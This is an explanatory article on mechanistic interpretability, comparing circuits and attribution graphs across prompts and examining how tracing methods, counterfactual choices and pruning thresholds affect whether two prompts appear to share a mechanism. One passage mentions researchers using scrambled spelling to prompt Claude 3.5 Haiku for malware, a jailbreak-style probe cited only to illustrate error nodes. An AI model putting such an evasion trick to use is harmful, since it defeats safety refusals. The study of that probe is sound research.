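# Comparing circuits and attribution graphs across prompts to judge whether a language model reuses one mechanism

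## What it means for two prompts to use the same mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside neural networks produce their outputs. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Researchers can graph the internal steps that lead from a prompt to the model's answer, then compare the graphs for two prompts. Similar graphs suggest but don't prove that the model handles both prompts by one mechanism, and that what tests have established about the first prompt also holds for the second.

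*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. On the Dallas prompt, internal representations of Dallas promote representations of Texas, which combine with those of "capital" to promote the answer, Austin. The Oakland graph has the same shape, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. Using the same mechanism can't require identical internal states, because the model would then name the same capital for both prompts.

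### Components, graphs and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information between positions, for instance from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the information at a single position. Because all these outputs are added to the same stream, a component can influence any later component, even one many layers later.

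A model's computational graph has the model's components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160M, a small research model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and 80,581 in Pythia-410M. A circuit is a small subgraph that reproduces much of the model's behavior on a task or a prompt. For the task of copying a token from earlier in the text, their circuits kept roughly 12% of the edges in the smaller model and 4% in the larger.

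Nodes can also be finer than components. A head or an MLP block does many unrelated jobs, so Lindsey and colleagues work with features, which are learned directions in the model's activations that often have a describable meaning, such as "Texas". Their attribution graphs show, for a single prompt, the direct effects of active features on one another and on the output.

Researchers mostly build on activation patching to find which components matter. It takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores each component's activations, the numbers it outputs. In the corrupted run, the model processes a variant that calls for a different answer. For example, the Oakland prompt could be the corrupted version of the Dallas prompt. In the third run, the researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from the other prompt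 and lets the rest of the computation continue. If patching a head's Oakland value into the Dallas run shifts the answer from Austin toward Sacramento, the answer depends on that head's output. Patching a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that component is enough to restore the original answer.

The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects which components end up in the circuit. Replacing Dallas with Oakland, for example, leaves the word "capital" unchanged. A component that responds only to "capital" therefore has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect and it is left out of the circuit, even if the model needs it to answer. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025), makes the general point that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Two graphs can thus differ simply because the researcher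 corrupted the prompts in different ways.

How good is a circuit once someone has found it? The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit, meaning that it switches those components off or overwrites them with corrupted values, and checks how much of the behavior survives. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The measure m is a difference in logits, the raw scores that the model gives to candidate next tokens. In the example, m is Austin's logit minus Sacramento's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 4 for the full model on the Dallas prompt and −4 when every component is overwritten with its Oakland value. If m is 2.4 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8.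 A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a faithfulness of 1 means that it matches the full model's logit difference.

A value near 1 on a single prompt is weaker evidence than it looks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can agree with the model on one sample while computing a vastly different function, just as two different curves can cross at one point. This matters a great deal when comparing prompts, because each graph often comes from a single sample.

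### Four senses of "same"

Jaccard overlap is a common score for the similarity of two circuits. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that occur in either. For example, a toy model might have a head A, an MLP block B and a later head C. If we ignore the edges that come straight from the input tokens, its graph on the Dallas prompt has the edges A→B, B→C and C→output, and its graph on the Oakland prompt has A→B, B→output and C→output. The graphs share two edges out of four distinct ones, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The overlap would be 1 if we counted nodes instead, because both graphs contain the same nodes.

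So the toy model uses the same components on both prompts but not the same edges. In the Dallas graph, C passes on what B has computed, so the answer goes through an intermediate step. In the Oakland graph, B and C feed the output in parallel, and C might just be retrieving a memorized link between Oakland and Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of route in the real model, where two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. Shared components are also common. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks overlap even between tasks as different as addition and grade-school science questions.

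Two prompts can share the same edges even when different information passes along them. An edge from A to B means that B's output depends on A's, but A's output is a vector with hundreds of dimensions, and B may respond to different parts of it on different prompts. For example, B might respond to a part that encodes "in Texas" on one prompt and to a part that encodes only "name of a city" on another, and the edge would look the same in both cases.

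In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced these signals, the low-dimensional parts of a component's output that cause a later head to attend where it does. They used GPT-2 small on sentences that the model must complete with the right one of two names. Head 9 in layer 9 moves the right name to the output whichever name comes first, but the signal that directs the head to that name changes with the order. In one order the signal marks the second item of a pair, and in the other it consists of looser cues about parallel structure. A comparison by components would count the head as shared and miss this difference.

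*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that state a task as an instruction with prompts that convey it through examples, and reports heads that are active in both styles and produce the same outputs in both. The matching outputs are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap alone, because a head used in two tasks often produces different outputs for each.

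For Dallas and Oakland, **same signals** can only mean signals of the same kind, since one signal represents Texas and the other California. Both stand for "the state that contains this city". Someone has to judge that the two correspond, usually from labels that researchers gave the features after looking at the texts that activate them.

Even a perfect match of signals between two runs describes only those two runs. A machine that adds and a machine that multiplies both return 4 when given 2 and 2, but if one input changes to 3, the adder returns 5 and the multiplier returns 6. The **same algorithm under intervention** requires that when a researcher changes an intermediate value, the output changes in the corresponding way on both prompts.

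Two prompts could have matching attribution graphs in a language model and still respond differently to the same intervention. Suppose that prompts about Dallas and Houston both produce a Texas signal on the same edges and both end in Austin. A researcher then replaces the Texas signal with a California one. The answer to the Dallas prompt changes to Sacramento, but the answer to the Houston prompt stays Austin, because a backup head that was inactive while the Texas signal was present now contributes a memorized link from Houston to Austin. Neither original graph would have shown that head. The Houston case is hypothetical, but Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which ablating an important head led others to increase their contribution. Lindsey and colleagues ran the Dallas half of the test by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from the Oakland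 prompt, and the model answered Sacramento. Interchange interventions make this kind of test systematic.

The tracing method behind those graphs has a similar gap. It works on a substitute model built from features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) correct this model so that every activation and output on the prompt exactly matches the original's. They warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms, and that the way to detect this is to perturb both and compare the effects.

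Whether two prompts use the "same algorithm" also depends on how finely one describes the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two descriptions as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They compare whole models rather than prompts, but their test case is relevant here too. They wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and built networks that follow each. All the networks scored above 96%, so accuracy could not distinguish them. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well their internal representations correspond, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting procedures. Sorting upward and sorting downward are the same algorithm if it is described as "sort,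 then check", but not if the description includes the direction. Similarly, "find the state, then name its capital" covers both Dallas and Oakland, while a description that mentions Texas covers only Dallas.

Two prompts can use the same algorithm without meeting all three of the other senses of sameness. Makou and colleagues kept the copying task fixed, varied only how common the copied words were, and got circuits with clearly different edges. Yet the edges found for only one frequency range also helped on the others, and the tests gave no reliable sign of different computations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar result for how models track which object is in which box. Models use largely different heads to attach an object to a box when the text describes the box's contents than when it puts a new object into the box, but patching experiments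 indicate that those heads do a similar job.

### From tested prompts to untested ones

People care about sameness of mechanism because nobody can test a model on every prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the prediction of behavior in untested settings among the things that knowledge of mechanisms could make possible. The argument goes like this. A model behaved well on a set of prompts. On a new prompt, its graph resembles the graphs from that set. So the same mechanism is at work, and so the model will behave well here too. A close relative of the problem appears in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), where a defender holds a trusted set of inputs with known normal behavior and must decide whether the output on a new input comes from the same mechanisms. (The method there measures how two inputs depend on the model's parameters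 and does not compare graphs.)

Prompts for the same task may not share a mechanism, so their graphs still need to be compared. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracts separate circuits for variants of a single task, such as name-completion sentences with three people or a different syntax. In all three models studied, there were pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit accounted for the model's behavior on the other variant.

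One weak step in the argument is the inference from similar graphs to the same mechanism. Graphs can share components or edges while their signals or algorithms differ, so comparing them can suggest a shared mechanism where there is none. The comparison can also miss a mechanism that is shared. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that several circuits with minimal overlap can each be faithful to one behavior, so a low similarity score may reflect which of these circuits the search returned. Feature graphs have a similar problem because two distinct features may contribute to one mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generalization they see in shared features as a lower bound.

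Using the same mechanism also does not guarantee the same behavior. A mechanism that works on every tested prompt can fail on a new one. "Find the state, then name its capital" works for Dallas, but Kansas and Missouri each have a Kansas City, and the procedure will produce a confident answer regardless. A new prompt can also activate another mechanism alongside the familiar one. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways running in parallel on almost every prompt they looked at, some of which competed, so finding a well-tested pathway on a new prompt does not show that it will determine the answer.

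Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using data on which the rules "as many closing as opening" and "properly nested" always agree. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of this familiar kind. On new strings, where the rules disagree, some one-layer models followed neither rule and classified strings by the first symbol alone. They cannot have been doing this on the familiar strings, because their accuracy there was too high. Li and colleagues suspect a circuit left over from early training that the model suppresses on familiar strings but not on new ones. Comparing only familiar strings would probably not reveal such a circuit. Even the parts that were visible on familiar strings did not always behave the same way on new ones. Among heads of the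 most common type that tracks nesting, a quarter attended on the new strings to the opposite tokens from those their earlier pattern implied, and the effects of ablating attention patterns on familiar and on new strings correlated at only 0.24.

The same experiments also give the argument some support. Models with heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, so internal structure was informative about untested behavior. But this was a statistical pattern across many trained models, and for the most common type of head, ablating the attention patterns made the models follow the nesting rule more closely.

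## How a graph is traced for a single prompt

A comparison of two graphs can only reveal differences that the tracing method recorded. Researchers trace graphs in three main ways. Patching methods test the edges of the original model and keep the ones that affect the answer. Attribution graphs come from a copy of the model that researchers have partly rebuilt out of features. ACC++ identifies which earlier components made each attention head attend where it did. Nodes and edges mean different things in each method, so it makes little sense to compare graphs from different methods.

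### Testing edges by patching

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated a search that researchers had previously done by hand. Its algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), usually works on the graph of attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever one component reads another's output. ACDC needs a prompt, a corrupted version of that prompt and a threshold τ.

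Patching an edge is more selective than patching a component. To remove the edge from A to C, ACDC gives C the value that A had on the corrupted prompt, while every other component that reads A still receives its current value. The search goes like this:

1. Start with the full graph, at the output node.
2. Take the edges that enter this node one at a time, and remove each one provisionally.
3. Run the model and compare its next-token probabilities with those of the intact model.
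4. If the removal has increased the discrepancy by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise, put the edge back.
5. Move one node back toward the input and repeat.

The measure of discrepancy is the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over every token t that could come next. P is the intact model's distribution and Q is the distribution after the removals. D is zero when the two are identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the divergence is 0.050 after some removals and that removing one more edge raises it to 0.052. If τ is 0.01, that edge stays removed because the increase of 0.002 is smaller than τ.

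The remaining graph can be very small. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and on this task ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

But each decision depends on the edges that ACDC has already removed. Suppose that heads A and B both pass C the information that the state is Texas, and that C needs it from only one of them. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still supplies the information. It then has to keep the other edge, so the graph shows one route where the model has two. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order of testing affected the results, and Makou and colleagues argue that small differences in the input can change which edges are kept. So even if the model uses both heads on two prompts, one graph could include only A's edge to C and the other only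 B's.

ACDC's results also depend on which activations it patches in. On two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, it did poorly with activations from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros.

### Estimating all the edges at once

Testing edges one by one is slow, since even GPT-2 small needs tens of thousands of runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which describe how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. EAP multiplies the gradient by the size of the change that patching would make:

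score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u is the output of component u on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of component v. L is the negative of the task metric, so a positive score means that corrupting the edge lowers the metric. If u has the same output on both prompts, the score is zero, which is why the choice of corrupted prompt matters.

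A gradient describes the loss only near the clean prompt, so it can misjudge the effect of patching. Suppose the loss is max(0, 1 − z), which falls as the activation z rises to 1 and then stays at zero. If z is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the gradient at z = 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. They call the method EAP-IG, for integrated gradients:

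score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

The vectors x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, meaning the numbers that represent the tokens as they enter the model. Partway along the path the model processes a blend, such as 40% Dallas and 60% Oakland, which no actual text could produce. The default is m = 5. If the activation in the example moves evenly from 0 to 2, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is −0.4. Multiplied by the difference of −2, this gives a score of 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1. (CEAP, a newer variant from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, allows for activations that move unevenly.)

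After scoring the edges, Hanna and colleagues keep those with large absolute scores, because an edge that pushes against the right answer is also part of the model's computation. They then drop any node that has no remaining path in or out. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, though circuits based on real patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both.

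Neither ACDC nor EAP-IG records what information travels along an edge. Both also commonly treat an edge as one unit across the whole prompt, so a head has a single node whether it acts at "Dallas" or at the last word. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that this can hide important edges. For example, a component's scores of +2 at one position and −2 at another add up to zero.

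### What averaging over prompts loses

Both methods can run on a single prompt, but researchers more often run them on many. ACDC then averages the KL divergence across prompts, and EAP-IG averages each edge's score. The result is a task circuit, which can lose three kinds of information about individual prompts.

Scores of opposite sign cancel across prompts, as they do across positions. Averaging also dilutes an edge that matters on only a few prompts. For example, an edge that scores 1.0 on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the others averages 0.1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt. If the model uses different circuits for different prompts, the average mixes them.

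*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small must choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. A circuit averaged over both groups would combine edges that the model seldom uses together on any one prompt. Testing whether two prompts share a mechanism therefore requires tracing them separately, because averaging them means assuming that they do.

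Tracing a single prompt makes it harder to check the circuit. On one prompt in the same paper, a 31-edge circuit had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but allowing more edges widened the gap to about 80. Extreme values like this mostly came from prompts where the full model's preference hardly changed between the corrupted and the clean input. That change is the denominator of faithfulness, so when it is close to zero, a small discrepancy produces an enormous ratio. The paper describes this as largely harmless, but it means a bad faithfulness score on one prompt is weak evidence of a bad circuit.

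### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs make the content of the computation visible by replacing MLP blocks with features. The tool for this is a transcoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train to imitate an MLP block. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as two steps:

a = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

The vector h is the block's input, and a is a long list of feature activations, most of which the function f sets to zero. The second step adds up the contributions of the active features to give ŷ, an approximation of the block's output. Training rewards an accurate ŷ and few active features, which helps give the features meanings that people can describe.

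Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of all later MLP blocks. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Its normalized reconstruction error is about 22%. Such errors add up when a transcoder replaces every MLP block at once. In a smaller 18-layer model, the version with replaced MLP blocks had the same top prediction as the original on only half of a set of test prompts.

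The graph therefore comes from a **local replacement model**, which matches the original on one specific prompt. To build it, the researchers first run the original model on that prompt and then make three changes:

- They add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder missed. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes.
- They freeze the attention patterns. An attention pattern is the set of weights with which a head reads from each position, and the local replacement model reuses the weights from the original run.
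- They freeze the normalization denominators. Transformers rescale the residual stream before a component reads it, and the divisor normally depends on the stream's content.

After these changes, only fixed multiplications and additions lie between one feature and the next. The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is then

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how strongly one unit of it affects the target, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a w of 0.5 to a Texas feature. The edge has a weight of 2. If another feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the Texas feature's total input is 2.5. Nothing is left over, because the incoming edges always add up to the target's input before its activation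 function applies.

Hanna and Ameisen specify that the edges are exact direct effects only when the attention patterns and normalization denominators are held fixed. In the original model, turning off the Dallas feature could also change where later heads attend, and the edge weight does not include that change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it farther away.

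The researchers measured the drift by changing features and comparing the effects in the two models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Still, the strength of one feature's influence on another in the graph, counting indirect paths, predicted fairly well the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

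The weights also hold for only one prompt. If a head attends strongly from the last word to "Dallas" on one prompt but only weakly on a rephrased one, w for the same pair of features will differ. A weaker edge in the second graph could therefore mean that the source feature was less active or that attention to its position was weaker. Telling these apart requires looking at activations and weights separately.

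Tracing a new prompt requires a transcoder but no corrupted version of the prompt. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The transcoder has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Hanna and Ameisen traced open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer.

Two graphs are comparable only if they come from the same transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. With per-layer transcoders, the graph had a seven-step path made only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed that path into features at layer 1.

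Some of the computation is missing from the graph even when the transcoder is good. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what produced them. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. Two graphs might contain the same features even though their error nodes stand for different computations.

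By default, the graph also leaves out inactive features, even though their inactivity can matter. For example, features for familiar names suppress the model's "can't answer" features. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The graph for the Jordan prompt alone would not show the suppressed features.

### What frozen attention hides

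Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head read from that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show how the model picked out that word.

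This is a serious gap when two prompts differ mainly in where the model attends. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, and then to whether it is red. In the yellow graph, features on "banana" feed a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes". In the red graph, they feed a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". The features on "banana" differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different results.

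The explanation was in the attention heads that carried the edges. One set of heads reads from "banana" when the color fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. The researchers tested this on the yellow prompt by changing only what these heads received from the color word, weakening a yellow feature and strengthening a red one. The model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The original attribution graphs showed where the two prompts diverged but not why. Two graphs could also have the same edge, with the same weight, carried by different heads.

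Kamath and colleagues recover this information by splitting each edge into the contributions of individual heads, and each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, such as yellow at one position and banana at the other. This requires a different kind of graph, built from features of the residual stream at every layer, in which effects that pass through MLP blocks are no longer linear. Their method also doesn't automatically identify why a head did not attend to the other positions. Frozen attention remains common, and Draye and colleagues list it as a limitation of their 2026 library.

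The number of heads that share an edge depends on the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports results for a model with sparse attention, whose heads read from few positions. Over ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2.

### Tracing attention with ACC++

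Franco and colleagues designed ACC++ to explain attention directly. It runs the original model once on the prompt, without a corrupted prompt or a transcoder. The nodes of its graph are components, and each edge is a signal, which here means what one component writes along a single direction.

The method relies on how a head chooses where to attend. For a destination position d, the head gives each available source position s a score:

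score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and Ω is the head's query-key matrix, which stays the same for all prompts. A softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, splits Ω into pairs of directions u_k and v_k, each pair with a strength σ_k. The score becomes a sum:

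score(d, s) = Σ σ_k (u_k · x_d)(v_k · x_s)

Each term is large when the destination contains a lot of u_k and the source contains a lot of v_k. So the head makes several comparisons in parallel, each between one direction at the destination and one at the source.

The vector x_d is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote at that position, so ACC++ can treat each pair of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate signal. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates, from 118 components (the heads and MLP blocks of the nine earlier layers, plus the token embeddings) and 64 directions.

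To find the candidates that matter, ACC++ first scores each candidate's contribution to the attention weight, using integrated gradients again. It then removes candidates one at a time, from highest score to lowest, recalculating the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold τ. The removed candidates become the edges that enter the head. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head places a weight of 0.70 on a name and that τ is 0.25. If removing the top candidate lowers the weight to 0.45 and removing the next lowers it to 0.20, the graph gets two edges. ACC++ does this separately for signals at the destination and at the source.

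It builds the whole graph backward, starting with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It finds the signals that made the attention heads among them attend where they did, then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals.

Scoring contributions to the final attention weight is one of the improvements over the predecessor, ACC. A signal that raises the scores of all positions equally has no effect on attention, because the softmax function responds only to differences. ACC used a linear substitute for attention and included many components that made no real difference. It also chose components and directions separately instead of testing each combination. Franco and colleagues compared the average size of the graphs on the name-completion sentences (the indirect object task):

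| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

A smaller graph is easier to read, but it may leave out backup signals. ACC++ stops listing signals once the attention weight falls below τ, even if some of the remaining ones could have supported the same choice. It also scores the candidates only once, so the ranking doesn't adjust as removals change the competition between positions.

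The threshold is a rule of thumb, and lower values give larger graphs. For the name-completion prompts, the researchers set it at 2.5 times the weight each position would get if the head attended evenly.

ACC++ can show that an MLP block wrote a signal that a later head responded to, but its biggest gap is that it doesn't trace what caused the block to write that signal. Suppose an MLP block turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and a later head attends to that position because of the Texas signal. The graph would contain the block and the signal but not the step from city to state. Attribution graphs have the opposite weakness, since they trace features through the MLP blocks but take attention as given.

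ACC++ also selects signals by their effect on attention, which is not the same as their effect on the answer. To test whether the two are connected, the researchers removed or strengthened sets of the selected signals on the name-completion task. This changed the model's performance much more than doing the same to random signals.

### What each unit lets a comparison see

Components are the easiest unit to match because every prompt passes through the same heads and MLP blocks. They are also the least informative, as head 9 in layer 9 showed. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study of the copying task. Their circuits consist of edges between components, so the study could not have detected the model handling prompts differently at particular token positions or with different features inside a component.

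The individual neurons of an MLP block are finer units, just as easy to match, and require no extra training. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so finding the same neuron in two graphs doesn't establish that it had the same function in both. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features more interpretable than neurons, but say neuron graphs can still be useful.

Comparing features can show that both prompts involve Texas, or that one involves Texas and the other California. But features may be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, so the measured similarity depends partly on their judgment.

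Signals capture what determines where a head attends, but each head has its own query-key matrix and so its own set of directions. If the same information goes to one head on the first prompt and a different head on the second, the two signals won't match, even if both heads use it in the same way.

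## How pruning thresholds change the graph

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers delete most of it before studying it. They usually compare these pruned graphs across prompts, not the full ones. The pruning rule can therefore make two nearly identical graphs look different, or hide a real difference between two graphs.

### Pruning by cumulative influence

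Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top of the ranking. To calculate influence, they first replace each edge weight with its absolute value and rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example, a Texas feature received 2 from a Dallas feature, 1 from another feature and −0.5 from an error node. After rescaling, these edges have strengths of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. An edge that suppresses a feature thus counts as much as one that promotes it equally strongly. (In a variant that sets negative weights to zero, the error node's edge would disappear.)

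The strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its edges. If the edge from the Texas feature to the Austin logit has a strength of 0.6, the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin has a strength of 0.57 × 0.6, or about 0.34. A node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges and I is the identity matrix, one formula gives this sum for every pair of nodes:

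B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The first term covers paths of one edge, the second paths of two edges, and so on. If the graph contains several possible next tokens, a node's influence is its average influence on those tokens, weighted by the model's probability for each.

Pruning then takes two steps:

1. Sort the nodes from highest to lowest influence, and keep them as long as their running total stays within 80% of the total for all nodes.
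2. Rescale the edges among the remaining nodes. Score each edge by multiplying its strength by the influence of the node it enters, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total.

Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve important paths in a graph that people can still read. The default settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues report how the graph changes with the threshold for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph accounts for.

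| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

All four versions use the same ranking of nodes, so each smaller set is contained in the larger ones. The Jaccard overlap between the nodes kept at 0.80 and those kept at 0.90 is therefore 55/137, or 0.40. The overlap between the nodes kept at 0.70 and those kept at 0.95 is only 0.11, although the prompt and the model's computation are the same.

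Two prompts therefore need the same thresholds, which software settings can make easy to miss. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present an open-source library for this method in *circuit-tracer*, and their example prunes edges at 0.95. The PyPI description of *circuit-tracer* lists a default of 0.98 and a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. Longer prompts activate more features, so this limit can cut more features from a long prompt's graph than from a short one's.

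### When the same threshold gives different graphs

Using identical thresholds doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose that two prompts have the same six edges, with these invented shares of the total influence:

| Edge | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| e2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| e3 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| e4 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| e5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| e6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With an edge threshold of 0.80, the running total for prompt A goes from 0.50 to 0.70 to 0.81, so pruning keeps e1, e2 and e3. For prompt B, e4 ranks third, so pruning keeps e1, e2 and e4. The graphs share two of four distinct edges, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5, even though the prompts differ by only 0.02 on each of two edges.

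The overlap also doesn't rise steadily as the threshold loosens. It is 1 at 0.65, where both graphs keep only e1 and e2, then drops to 0.5, and returns to 1 at 0.85, where both keep the first four edges.

The graph can even depend on whether pruning keeps the item that takes the running total past the threshold. In the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published, the edge rule keeps that item and the node rule drops it. The node rule would stop at 0.70 on these numbers and leave two identical graphs.

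One remedy is to measure overlap at many cut-offs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports both overlap and faithfulness across a range of edge counts. Overlap alone would not be enough, since a method could get a perfect overlap score by selecting the same circuit for every task.

### Fixed counts, absolute thresholds and faithfulness targets

Researchers can keep a fixed number of edges or nodes, often called the top K, instead of a share of the influence. The two rules give different comparisons when influence is more spread out on one prompt than on the other. Suppose the same six edges rank in the same order on prompt C as on prompt A, but their influences on prompt C are 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.10.

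| Rule | Kept for A | Kept for C | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of influence | e1 to e3 | e1 to e5 | 0.6 |
| Top 3 edges | e1 to e3 | e1 to e3 | 1 |
| Top 5 edges | e1 to e4, and e5 or e6 | e1 to e5 | 1 or 0.67 |

When pruning keeps a fixed share of the influence, the score partly reflects how concentrated that influence is. The overlap of 0.6 is the highest possible for sets of three and five edges. Keeping three edges per graph gives a perfect score, but those edges carry 81% of the influence for prompt A and only 60% for prompt C, so the comparison would not detect a difference in the remaining 40%.

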